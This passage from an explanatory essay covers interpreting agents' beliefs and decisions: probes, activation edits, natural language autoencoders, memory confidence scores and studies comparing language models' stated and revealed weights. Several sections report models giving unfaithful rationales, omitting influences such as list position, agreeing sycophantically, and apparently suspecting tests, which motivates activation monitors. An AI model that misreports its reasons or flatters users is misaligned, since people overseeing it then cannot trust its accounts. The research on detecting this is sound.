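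| Obstacles, 6 × 6 grid | 7 | 22 | 9 | 24 | 9 |
| Refuelling, 6 × 6 grid | 5 | 50 | 39 | 555 | 45 |
| Collecting rocks | 52 | 627 | 740 | 22,634 | 3,578 |
| Avoiding a pursuer | 9 | 447 | 209 | 121,837 | 1,381 |
| Intercepting a target | 5 | 575 | 289 | 176,714 | 19,551 |

A person can read the trees in the first two rows, but nobody will understand an agent by reading 19,551 tree nodes.

Azeem and colleagues found a way to shrink the transition trees further for controllers that planning software builds backwards from the goal. The controller steps back one memory state at a time instead of jumping directly to any earlier one. In their example with ten memory states, this reduces the number of possible jumps the trees have to distinguish from 45 to 18. It raised the average reduction in tree size from a factor of 13.5 to 16.4, although it made the trees larger on one interception problem.

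### What a person still has to work out

Even small trees list rules without the reasons for them. In the refuelling problem, a rover has to cross a slippery grid without running out of fuel. Following the trees for its first memory state, it goes south, east, north to the wall and west to the wall, refuelling whenever it can. Azeem and colleagues had to notice for themselves that the rover was going in circles. It keeps returning to the fuel station in its starting corner until it happens to reach a second station nearer the goal, which it can do by slipping an extra square on both the southward and the eastward move.

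In the obstacle problem, a robot starts in one of four squares and can't tell which. It moves one square south, three west and three south, then goes east until it reaches the exit. Each memory state contains only a direction. A person has to work out that the states together count steps, and that the robot goes all the way west to reach a known column wherever it started. The trees don't represent the robot's uncertainty about its position, which is the reason for the route.

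The researchers judged the trees by whether they themselves came to understand the policy, a test they admit is subjective. They also had trouble with a controller for treating heart disease, because its planner had explored only part of the problem and filled the gaps with random choices between treatments. They conclude that a doctor would have to interpret these choices.

### Reading the belief with a probe

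Probing looks for the belief in the network as it is. Researchers run the agent in a simulation where they can calculate the correct belief by Bayes' rule. At each step they record the hidden state h and the correct probability p, and they train a simple model, the probe, to predict p from h. The usual choice is linear:

p̂ = v · h + c

Here v is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and c is a constant. If the probe is accurate on new trips, the hidden state contains information about the belief.

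*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) measured the mutual information between recurrent agents' hidden states and the correct beliefs, meaning how much one reveals about the other. As the agents learned, this information increased for variables that mattered to the task and decreased for variables that did not. A probe may therefore fail to recover a belief because the variable does not matter to the task. For example, a delivery robot trained with w = 10 should take the corridor even if a crowd is certain, so its network could lose all information about crowds without reducing its reward.

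Transformers, the networks behind language models, can also represent beliefs. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences produced by a process with hidden states. A linear map from the activations recovered the correct beliefs about those states, even when the set of possible beliefs formed a fractal. These transformers made predictions but did not choose actions.

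### Testing whether the agent uses it

An accurate probe shows that the belief can be read from the network, but the agent may not use it. The probe may be computing the belief itself. If the robot's hidden state merely stored its two readings, a slightly more flexible probe could calculate all three beliefs from them. Or the network may represent the belief while the robot's route depends on something else, as with the leftover charging-station rule.

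Changing the belief inside the network tests for this. With a linear probe, the smallest change that makes it read p′ instead of p̂ is

h′ = h + (p′ − p̂) v / ‖v‖²

Suppose the robot has had two "crowded" readings and an engineer changes the hidden state so that the probe reads 0.2. If the robot uses this representation of the belief, it should now take the corridor. Lowering the probe's reading further, to 0.003, should not change the route. The engineer should also try equally large changes to the hidden state in random directions, because any large enough disturbance might alter the route.

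Li, Hopkins and colleagues ran a test of this kind in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), on a transformer that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from earlier moves. They trained probes to read the board from the transformer's activations, then changed the activations so that the probes read a different board. The transformer's predictions mostly shifted to moves that were legal on the new board. Because the earlier moves fully determine the board, the transformer represented a state rather than a probability, but the same test works for both.

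A failed test is harder to interpret because the engineer may have left a second copy of the belief in the network unchanged, or the change may have produced a hidden state unlike any that occurred during training.

### Guesses stored as facts

Anyone can read the notes a language-model agent keeps, but the notes may leave out how uncertain the agent should have been. Suppose such an agent controls the delivery robot. After one "crowded" reading, it writes "The corridor is crowded", although the evidence supports a probability of only 0.69. On later trips, it reads the note and takes the detour. Because it neither scans nor enters the corridor, nothing corrects the note. Once the chance of a crowd has returned to 20%, each detour carries a penalty of 10, compared with 8 for the corridor.

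If asked why it took the detour, the agent can answer that the corridor is crowded. This explanation may be faithful, since the note did lead to the detour. But the agent's certainty came from the wording of the note, and no observation justified it.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this a self-reinforcing error in *Belief Memory*. In their example, an online service times out several times and the agent records that the service has failed. The service may only have been limiting requests temporarily, but the agent avoids it from then on, so it never finds out. Correcting the note to "the service works" doesn't solve the problem, because the agent reverses the note after the next timeout.

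Their system, BeliefMem, keeps several possible conclusions about the same thing, each with a score. A new conclusion starts with a score between 0.7 and 0.9. Later evidence of strength Δ, which the language model estimates, raises the score p to

p′ = min(1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), 0.99)

Evidence for a competing conclusion cuts the score to 0.25. When the agent consults its memory, it sees the competing conclusions with their scores.

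Liao and colleagues describe the scores as measures of confidence, not calibrated probabilities, and the two can differ greatly. The table assumes that the language model assigns every reading a strength of 0.7.

| Readings | BeliefMem's score for "crowded" | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| One "crowded" | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Two "crowded" | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Five "crowded" | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| Five "crowded", then one "clear" | 0.25 | 0.9994 |

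In the last row, a single "clear" reading outweighs five "crowded" ones, and "clear" enters the memory as a new conclusion with a score of at least 0.7. The minimum starting score also exaggerates weak evidence. With the damaged sensor, which is right only 60% of the time, one "crowded" reading justifies a probability of 0.27 that the corridor is crowded, and the robot should still take it. BeliefMem would store a score of at least 0.7. An explanation that quoted these scores as probabilities would misrepresent the evidence, even though it reported the memory accurately.

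Even so, BeliefMem did better than other memory systems on two benchmarks, one with questions about long conversations and one with simulated household tasks.

| System | Conversation score (F1, out of 100) | Household tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| BeliefMem | 42.4 | 59.9% |
| Best competing system | 41.0 | 54.0% |
| BeliefMem without scores at retrieval | 28.5 | 51.8% |
| BeliefMem with one conclusion per entry | 22.6 | 28.7% |

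BeliefMem performed roughly twice as well as the reduced version in the last row, which stores single conclusions instead of alternatives. Most of that gap must come from something other than keeping alternatives, because the best competing systems also store single conclusions and did far better than the reduced version. BeliefMem's lead over those systems, 1.4 points and 5.9 percentage points, is a fairer guide to the benefit. When the researchers planted false conclusions in the household agent's memory, BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many of them as a memory with single conclusions did. They did not test whether BeliefMem improved the agent's explanations.

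### A separate module for the belief

Chattopadhayay and Halder compute the belief outside the language model. Their Belief-State Engine is a small program that applies Bayes' rule to each observation and gives the language model only the resulting probabilities, not the history. The operator can look up the exact belief behind every action, and the wording of old notes can't influence the choice. The program needs a correct POMDP model of the task, which agents in open-ended settings rarely have.

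A test of the engine used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on the tiger problem. One version of the agent saw only the latest observation, another kept a summary of its beliefs in words, and a third used the engine. Each played 40 games. The first two always opened a door after the sound they started with, without listening again, and each succeeded in 32 games (80%). The version with the engine listened 1.45 times on average and succeeded in 38 (95%). But in a separate run of 25 games with the same settings, it succeeded in 84%, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

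The engine guarantees a correct belief if its POMDP is correct, but it doesn't guarantee a good decision, because the language model still chooses the action. Chattopadhayay and Halder point out that an engineer can therefore examine how well the model chooses from a given belief separately from how well it would track beliefs itself.

On a larger task, a simulated attack on a network of six machines, the three versions showed no clear difference in reward but did differ in consistency. Chattopadhayay and Halder compared the agent's choices after pairs of histories that supported the same belief. The agent chose entirely different actions in at least a quarter of the 24 pairs when it had a belief summary in words, but its choices usually matched when it had the engine. Because of budget limits, they ran only two of the six comparison methods they had planned and did not repeat the experiment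 with another model.

### Translating activations into text

Most language-model agents have no such engine, and their written notes may not contain everything that affects their actions. Some researchers therefore try to translate the agent's activations into words. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations, which can reveal more than a probe that outputs one number. This training requires examples with known answers, but researchers seldom know what an activation represents.

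Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers by using two models. The first turns an activation h into a description z, and the second tries to rebuild h from z alone. Training reduces the error

E‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

where ĥ(z) is the rebuilt activation. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a shorter account of the same work, explains that nobody can check a description directly against the thought it is supposed to express, so the researchers count it as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. The finished systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The rest is missing from the text, and it could include a belief that matters to a decision.

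Researchers used the method to uncover a mistaken belief about something the model could not see. An early version of the language model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. In five conversations with different languages, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the model switched to it.

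The descriptions also contain false details. A description of a text about a royal dynasty might mention a king who does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right and that claims repeated at neighbouring words are more likely to be true. They therefore look for repeated themes and confirm them by other means. For example, they tested whether Claude suspected it was being tested by making the inputs more realistic, because they had no known belief to check the descriptions against. The descriptions then mentioned tests less often.

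The researchers also tested whether the model uses what the text describes. While Claude was writing a couplet, a description of its activation suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit-related words in the description with mouse-related ones, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and added the difference to Claude's own activation. When they made this change strong enough, the couplet ended on "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is evidence that the plan affected the writing, but because the edit worked only about half the time, it can't confirm the reason for any single action.

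Even an accurate description such as "suspects that the corridor is crowded" would be too vague to determine whether the delivery robot should take the corridor. It fits a belief of 0.25, at which the robot should take it, as well as one of 0.69, at which it should not.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary results for the J++ lens, a method that reads out concepts from a model's intermediate layers. It found the intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions of the lens.

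Demand for such tools is growing because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. An engineer investigating a detour could use a translation to decide which belief to test, then change that belief in the network and see whether the route changes.

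## How a stated rationale can be wrong about a sound action

Most people who ask about a detour will get a sentence or two of explanation, which can be false even when the robot acted correctly. Robot A (p = 0.2, w = 80) is right to take the detour, because the corridor costs 12 and the detour costs 10. But if the customer hears "The corridor was probably crowded", that rationale is wrong, because A believed the corridor was probably clear.

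### Where the words come from

A program can write the rationale by filling in a template with the planner's numbers. A separate narrator can look at the situation and the action and supply a reason. The agent can also explain its own decision.

| Source | What goes in | What determines the wording | How the operative reason can get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | The planner's stored belief, weights and costs | Rules that designers wrote in advance | The template has no place for it, or another part of the program chose the route |
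| Separate narrator | The scene and the action | Training to sound like people or to satisfy them | The belief and weights never reach the narrator |
| Agent's own report | The agent's notes, and perhaps traces of its earlier computation | Training to give coherent, helpful answers | The agent may have no usable record of how it chose |

A template is safest when its words depend on stored numbers rather than on the action alone. If a program prints "The corridor was probably crowded" after every detour, the sentence will be right for Robot B (p = 0.8, w = 20) and wrong for Robot A, even though the program could have looked up both robots' beliefs.

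A narrator that receives only the scene and the action can't avoid this error, because its input is the same for robots A and B. More training won't help, since that input doesn't include the numbers that distinguish them.

An agent's own report could draw on more information than a separate narrator's, because when an agent built on a language model explains itself, the network that writes the explanation is usually the one that chose the action. But *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that such models have no access to the processes behind their outputs. On this view, an explanation is just more generated text. This may be too strong, since a transformer can still use activations from the moment of choice while it writes. Researchers can test this by comparing the weights a model reports giving its objectives with those its choices reveal. If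 someone asks about a robot's detour last Tuesday, though, the model may have only a log of readings and actions. It then has to infer what a sensible robot would have been thinking, as a separate narrator does.

Herrewijnen and colleagues add two other worries. Asking a model to explain its choice can change what it chooses. Models also tend to agree with the people they talk to, so either robot may answer yes if a customer asks, "Was it because of the crowd?"

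### Five misleading accounts of one detour

A rationale can misstate the belief, the weight or the purpose behind an action. It can also omit an objective or cite a consideration that the agent never used. Each sentence in the table could be given as a rationale for A's detour at p = 0.2.

| Error | What the customer hears | What was true of A | What the customer may wrongly expect |
|---|---|---|---|
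| Wrong belief | "The corridor was probably crowded." | A put the chance of a crowd at 20% | A will use the corridor when a crowd is only 50% likely |
| Wrong weight | "I count a collision as 20 minutes of delay." | A counts it as 80 minutes | A will use the corridor at p = 0.2 |
| Wrong purpose | "I wanted to see whether the other wing was busy." | A had no use for that information | A will stop taking the detour once it knows about the other wing |
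| Omitted objective | "I wanted to avoid a collision." | A also weighed the extra minutes | A will take a detour of any length |
| Invented consideration | "The corridor floor was wet." | A has no information about floors | A will use the corridor when the floor is dry |

Stating the wrong weight makes a sound action look like a mistake. Someone who knows that p = 0.2 and hears that a collision counts as 20 minutes will calculate the equivalent of 6 minutes for the corridor and conclude that A should have used it.

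"I wanted to avoid a collision" is the only true sentence of the five. It may be enough for a customer who only wants to know what the robot was trying to avoid. But A would give up the detour if it took more than 12 minutes, and someone planning to close part of that route for repairs would need to know this.

### What a false reason costs

Suppose the customer takes "probably crowded" to mean an 80% chance, and the robot's screen correctly shows that it compared a cost of 12 with a cost of 10. The customer can then solve for the weight:

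4 + 0.5 × w × 0.8 = 12, so w = 20

This is Robot B's weight. B switches to the detour at p = 0.60, while A switches at p = 0.15. The customer will therefore mispredict A whenever A's belief is between 0.15 and 0.60, even if the screen shows that belief correctly on later trips. The table gives four such trips, all starting from a 20% chance of a crowd, with the corridor's cost in brackets.

| What A's sensor reports | A's belief | What the customer expects | What A does |
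|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear", from a 90% accurate sensor | 0.03 | Corridor (4.3) | Corridor (5.1) |
| Nothing | 0.20 | Corridor (6) | Detour (12) |
| "Crowded", from a 65% accurate sensor | 0.32 | Corridor (7.2) | Detour (16.7) |
| "Crowded", from a 90% accurate sensor | 0.69 | Detour (10.9) | Detour (31.7) |

If A always takes one reading from the good sensor, the customer's predictions will all be correct. The false rationale causes trouble only when the evidence is weak or missing, which is when someone is most likely to need an explanation.

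A false rationale can also lead to a harmful repair. Suppose an engineer knows that the corridor is crowded one day in five and concludes from "probably crowded", again read as 80%, that A overestimates the chance by a factor of four. A's estimate of p = 0.2 was correct, but the engineer changes the software to divide A's estimates by four. A now starts each trip with p = 0.05, calculates a cost of 6 for the corridor and goes in. The true expected cost is still 12, so the repair raises A's expected cost by 2 minutes a trip under its own weights and causes an average of one collision every ten trips.

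### Why good results hide the error

A company that checks its robots will probably look at delivery times and collisions. A's detours take 10 minutes and cause no collisions, regardless of the rationale A gives. The company could also check whether each route was the best one given the evidence, and A would pass that test too. Since nobody has a reason to investigate a successful trip, nobody compares the rationale with the stored belief.

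Comparing the rationale with the corridor helps a little more. One empty corridor doesn't refute "probably crowded", but over 100 trips the company would find the corridor crowded on about 20 and see that the sentence was false. But Robot B would produce the same record if its narrator reported B's belief faithfully. The company would still have to look up the belief to find out whether the robot or the narrator was wrong.

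Even a poor action may not reveal that the model explaining it is unreliable. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) found in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* that language models explaining an energy agent's actions mostly justified the inferior ones.

### Narrators that learned from players

Some researchers have built narrators that don't have to describe the agent's reasons. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) introduced AI rationalization, which explains an agent's behaviour as if a person had performed it. They argued that people often can't say how they reached a decision and invent a plausible account when pressed, yet others still find these accounts informative. They hoped machines could produce similar accounts quickly and that non-experts would understand them easily. They acknowledged that the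 accounts need not match the agent's decision process, and that more accurate explanations might have to supplement them.

Their test case was *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river by jumping between logs. Twelve people thought aloud while playing, which produced 225 pairs of actions and reasons. The researchers turned these into rules for generating sentences and trained a neural network to translate a game situation and a move into a sentence. On three maps, the network's sentences matched the right rule 69% to 80% of the time, compared with 17% to 20% for always using the most common rule. These scores measure how well the network's sentences match rules based on the players' reasons, not whether the sentences describe how the agent chose its moves.

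The researchers then asked 53 people to imagine depending on robots to fetch their food through a dangerous area. Three robots moved identically, but one gave reasons, one announced its moves and one displayed numbers. The robot that gave reasons received the most first-place rankings for satisfaction. One participant said that its comments let them get into the robot's mind, although the comments were generated by a network trained on people's comments.

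In a larger version of the study, *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) collected more than 2,000 spoken reasons from 60 Frogger players, pausing the game after each move so that the player could explain it. They trained one narrator on a 7 × 7 window around the frog and another on the whole board. For the same step to the right, the first narrator's rationale was that the frog was avoiding cars, and the second's was that it was moving to a more central position to have more time to react. Both rationales sound reasonable, but they give different purposes for the step.

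In a comparison by 65 people, most preferred the narrator that saw the whole board.

| Question | Preferred the narrow view | Preferred the whole board |
|---|---|---|
| Which gives you more confidence in the agent? | 15 | 48 |
| Which would you want after a mistake? | 17 | 46 |
| Which would you want after an unexpected action? | 18 | 45 |

The researchers had found that a learning agent could play well while seeing only a limited window. A system that narrates such an agent's actions could therefore appeal to people by mentioning cars and logs that the agent never saw. People liked the longer explanations for their detail and apparent foresight, but the questions did not test whether that foresight was real.

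The study couldn't have measured faithfulness anyway, because the moves it showed came from human players, not an agent. In an earlier experiment, 128 participants rated the generated sentences above randomly chosen ones and below the best human ones. Some judged how understandable a sentence was by whether they would have given the same reason themselves. A narrator for the delivery robot, trained on couriers' comments, might do well by that standard. If couriers usually take the long way round because they expect a crowd, the narrator would learn to give that reason, which would sound right after A's detour.

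### A narrator that runs code

Newer narrators can run an analysis before they answer. In *TalkToAgent*, one language model reads the user's question and chooses an analysis tool, and another explains the results. The tools can estimate how much each input contributed to an action, split the expected reward by objective and by time, or simulate an alternative. When a question needs new code, a third model writes it, a fourth checks that it does what the user asked, and a fifth helps fix errors.

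The test system was a simulated plant with four connected water tanks and two pumps. On 90 sample questions, the version using GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, chose the right kind of tool 97.5% of the time when its instructions included a few examples and 96.6% of the time without them. One analysis found that the first pump responded mainly to errors in the second tank's level, and the second pump to errors in the first tank's. A narrator that had seen only the plant might have paired each pump with the tank of the same number.

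These percentages show that the system usually ran a relevant calculation, but not how often the final explanation stated the result correctly. The researchers judged that only by reading examples. The language model that writes the explanation is also told to relate the results to the plant and keep the answer short, so it could add or omit information.

Explaining the delivery robot's detour would require a tool that *TalkToAgent* lacks. *TalkToAgent* assumes that the agent sees the whole state, so none of its tools returns a belief. Its simulations also follow only the most probable future, in which A finds the corridor clear, so a language model might invent a reason for the detour. AXIS, a driving system that also runs simulations, has the same gap. If a tool returned p = 0.2 and w = 80, the language model could use them to explain the detour, and someone could check the explanation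 against those two numbers.

### People misreport their reasons too

The argument for AI rationalization relied on the idea that people don't fully know their own reasons. The best-known evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In what they presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 people which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When interviewers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered. Position also affected the choices of 378 people who compared four different nightgowns. Any choice of stockings was sound because the pairs were identical, but the reasons people gave were in doubt.

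In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon". Later, they were given a category, such as detergents, and named the first example that came to mind. Memorising a related pair raised the average frequency of a target answer, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. When the experimenters suggested that the words might have had an effect, about a third agreed, but these reports didn't match the actual effect well. For some targets nobody reported an influence, and for others many more people reported one than the words could have influenced.

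Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices by looking for a plausible cause, much as an observer would. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by asking participants to read about a job applicant and judge her intelligence, flexibility, sympathy and likability. The researchers varied details such as her appearance and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, then asked participants how each detail had influenced their judgements. The participants' reports correlated with the true effects at 0.94 for intelligence, but only between −0.31 and 0.14 for the other three judgements. Observers who read only a summary of each detail were about as accurate as the participants on all four judgements, with a correlation of 0.98 for intelligence. Even an accurate report may therefore come from general knowledge about what influences people.

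Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some participants may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Smith and Miller (1978) objected that the theory as stated could not be falsified and that some of the studies used inappropriate statistics. When they reanalysed the job-applicant experiment, they found clear evidence that people did have access to their own reasoning.

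Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, repeat another of Smith and Miller's objections, about the stockings. People examined the pairs from left to right. Suppose they followed the rule "prefer this pair if it is no worse than the last one". Because the pairs were identical, this rule would always select the rightmost pair. Position would have influenced the choice only by setting the order of the comparisons, and someone who said they chose by quality would have correctly reported the rule. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself.

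The same distinction applies to robots. If A's designers set w = 80 after an expensive accident, A can leave the accident out of its explanation without misreporting its reasons.

Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that poor measures of awareness weaken the evidence for unconscious influences, but think that Newell and Shanks understate that evidence. Newer experiments suggest that people can know a good deal about their trade-offs. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between homes or between films that differed on nine attributes, and then to report how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between the reported weights and the weights estimated from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. A group of 147 decision scientists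 had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

Many participants had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were nearly as high when these participants were excluded. The researchers also paid other people to infer the weights after seeing all of a participant's choices. These observers did worse than the participants by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the participants probably had some information that their behaviour didn't reveal. Unlike the people looking at stockings, the participants had known from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose. Their options also came with clearly labelled attributes.

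These results can't settle whether an artificial agent knows its own reasons, but comparing its explanations with observers' guesses is a useful test. Anyone who saw the detour might guess that the corridor was probably crowded, so A could say this without knowing its own reasons. But if A reports p = 0.2 and w = 80, and the planner's records agree, it has given information that no observer could have learned from the detour alone.

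### Reasons to check instead of believe

A rationale may be useful even when it doesn't describe what caused the action. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a language model's explanations as arguments that people can evaluate. A medical system could present the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to a doctor. How the system came up with the evidence wouldn't matter much, because the doctor would judge it. They also suggest using several models to argue for different views, so that a person sees objections that one model might leave out.

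An argument for A's detour could be "With a 20% chance of a crowd, and a collision counting as 80 minutes, the corridor comes to 12 minutes and the detour to 10." A building manager can check the arithmetic, compare the 20% with the records and question the 80 minutes. The manager asked whether the detour was justified, so the argument works as an answer even if the leftover charging-station rule chose the route.

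"The corridor was probably crowded" fails even as an argument. A manager who checked the records would find that the corridor is crowded only one day in five, and might reject a sound detour. A customer who wanted fewer detours could use the same records to win a complaint against the stated reason, but this would not change A's route, because A already puts the chance of crowding at 20%. To change the route, the customer would have to dispute the 80, which is not in the rationale.

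People may also find it hard to evaluate an explanation purely as an argument for an action when it sounds like the agent's account of why it acted. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people often found language models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. If no one has checked an explanation against the planner, it would help to label it "reasons for taking the detour" rather than "why I took the detour".

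They want explanations to be both faithful and useful, and write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon." Requiring faithfulness seems too strict for the doctor, who can check the medical evidence independently and makes the decision. It suits the delivery robot better, because the robot has already acted and will act again before anyone reviews its reasons. An engineer who wants to prevent the next unnecessary detour needs to know whether to change the belief, the weight or the charging-station rule.

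## Whether language models can report what they weigh

An engineer who wants to change how a robot trades time against collisions first has to know what trade-off it makes now. If a planner chose the route, the engineer can look up the weight it used. The engineer can't look up a language model's trade-off this way, but can ask the model what mattered most. Researchers can check its answer by having the model choose many times between varied options and estimating from those choices how heavily it weighs each attribute.

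### Weights inferred from choices

Suppose a language model picks the delivery robot's routes, and each prompt gives the travel time and expected collisions for both routes. A researcher varies these figures at random, records the choices and fits a logistic regression, a formula that turns the differences between two options into the probability of choosing one of them:

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂

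P is the probability that the model takes the corridor, d₁ is the corridor's travel time minus the detour's, and d₂ is the same difference for expected collisions. β₀ measures any preference for the corridor when the routes are equal on both measures. Fitting the regression means finding the values of β that make the recorded choices most probable. For two options, the regression formula is the softmax rule, so it allows for occasional poor choices.

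Suppose the fit gives β₀ = 0, β₁ = −0.5 per minute and β₂ = −40 per collision. Then β₂/β₁ is 80, so the model's choices imply that it gives one collision the same weight as 80 minutes, as Robot A does. Each attribute's contribution to a particular choice is its coefficient times the difference in that attribute between the options.

| Attribute | Corridor | Detour | Difference | Coefficient | Contribution |
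|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time (minutes) | 4 | 10 | −6 | −0.5 | +3 |
| Expected collisions | 0.1 | 0 | +0.1 | −40 | −4 |

The contributions add up to −1, so P = 1 / (1 + e) ≈ 0.27, and the model should take the detour 73% of the time. When it does, collisions contributed most to the choice. These contributions resemble the bars of reward decomposition, except that they come from observed choices rather than the agent's own program.

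The coefficients are the model's revealed weights. Its stated weights are the ones it gives when someone asks.

### The attribute a model names

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested whether language models can report what they weigh when choosing between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option beat the other on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. The model had to pick the option with the better five-year outcome and name the most important attribute, in a single line such as "A. Safety."

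The researchers tested four families of small models, each with and without extended reasoning. For each theme and model setting, they fitted a regression to 4,800 answers on 400 problems and tested it on 1,200 answers to 100 new ones. Every problem appeared in four versions, with the attributes and options in different orders, so that a habit of picking the first option would not be mistaken for a preference.

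The regression predicted 80.4% of the new choices. A rule that gave all four attributes equal weight predicted 69.2%, and a rule that just counted each option's advantages predicted 63.4%. The models therefore weighed the attributes unequally and fairly consistently. But they named the attribute with the largest fitted contribution in only 61.0% of cases.

The table averages the results over the three themes. The first figure in each cell is without extended reasoning and the second is with it.

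| Model | Choices predicted | Named attribute matches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5%, 85.5% | 69.5%, 78.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.6%, 80.2% | 47.8%, 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.4%, 81.5% | 60.3%, 69.0% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 77.1%, 65.3% | 56.3%, 43.6% |

In every theme, extended reasoning improved the match for three of the families and worsened it for Ministral. Ministral's reasoning version is a separate release of the model. The regression also predicted Ministral's choices poorly, so it may often have picked out the wrong attribute.

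Asking another way made little difference. In a fresh conversation, the same model scored how decisive each attribute was, from 0 to 1. The highest-scoring attribute matched the fitted one 61.3% of the time.

The models did not name attributes arbitrarily. In two control versions of the drug problems, Freedman and Toni replaced durability with the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. The models named these attributes in 0.2% to 0.3% of answers, and they had the largest contribution in the regression in under 2%. However, a model that named whatever sounds important in a drug would also pass this test.

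### How much of the mismatch is real

Some of the mismatch comes from near ties. If efficacy contributes 1.5 to a choice and safety contributes 1.4, a model that names safety is hardly wrong. In the quarter of choices where the two largest contributions were closest, the named attribute differed from the one with the largest fitted contribution 42.0% of the time. Where the gap was widest, it still differed 11.0% of the time, which near ties can't explain.

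The scoring accounts for more of the mismatch. For the 61.0% figure, the researchers took the fitted attribute from the option that the regression predicted, even when the model had chosen the other one. This happened in 19.6% of cases. In those cases the fitted attribute favours the option that the model rejected, so any reason the model gave for its actual choice counted as wrong. If models always name an advantage of the option they chose, the match among the correctly predicted choices is 61.0 / 80.4, or about 76%.

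But 76% is less impressive than it looks, because there are few sensible answers. If the researchers drew the levels evenly, then in 24% of the problems each option has exactly one advantage, so the only sensible reason for the choice is automatically the right one. Over all the problems, a model that named one of its option's advantages at random would match at least 59% of the time.

The regression is also only a reconstruction of how the model decides. Freedman and Toni tried two alternatives. One let a two-level difference count for more or less than twice a one-level difference, and the other estimated a separate probability for each combination of differences. The rate of matches with the named attribute barely changed, at 60.9% and 60.5%. In the three main themes, any two of the three methods picked out the same attribute at least 93% of the time. The mismatch therefore doesn't depend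 on the exact formula, although all three methods could share an error because they use the same choices.

In a more direct test, the researchers removed or neutralised one attribute at a time in 314 choices where the named and fitted attributes differed.

| Change to the problem | Choice changed, fitted attribute | Choice changed, named attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the attribute | 59.2% | 36.0% |
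| Set both options to medium on it | 59.6% | 30.6% |

The regression was usually the better guide to what the choice depended on. The figures for the named attribute may be mostly noise, since across all the models, two answers to the same problem disagreed about 27% of the time anyway when the order of presentation could vary.

The same pattern appeared when Freedman and Toni gave two of the models a choice between hospital cybersecurity plans with six attributes. The regression predicted 84.7% and 89.0% of choices, while the named attribute matched in 64.4% and 56.0% of them. Here they scored the match against the option the model chose, so the scoring problem doesn't arise.

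### An influence that models leave out

All the attributes in those regressions are reasons a person would accept. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, also measured the effect of the order in which hotels were listed, which nobody would accept as a reason. They asked twelve language models to recommend one of five hotels and give a reason in a sentence or two. They randomized the hotels' order, ratings, prices and other attributes.

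For each model, the researchers ranked the attributes twice, by their effect on its recommendations and by how often its reasons mentioned them. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.59 to 0.85, so the reasons were broadly informative. Guest rating and price had by far the largest effects. The reasons were misleading about some of the smaller effects.

| Attribute | Share of total influence, all models | Share of reasons mentioning it |
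|---|---|---|
| Number of reviews | 9.4% | Low |
| Position on the list | 4.1% | 0.7% at most |
| Chain or independent | 2.0% | Up to 55% for one model |

Being first on the list affected recommendations about as much as a $12 cut in the nightly price. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, being first raised the chance of a recommendation by about 26 percentage points. Like the shoppers who compared identical stockings, the models almost never mentioned position.

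Mentioning a hotel's chain is weaker evidence than stating a weight for it, because the mention may only describe the hotel. The influence figures are averages over all twelve models, so chains may have had more influence on the model that kept mentioning them than the average suggests. The result for position is harder to dismiss. If a language model tended to pick whichever route came first in its prompt, a regression on only minutes and collisions would miss this, and the model's own account probably would too.

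### Weights that common sense can't supply

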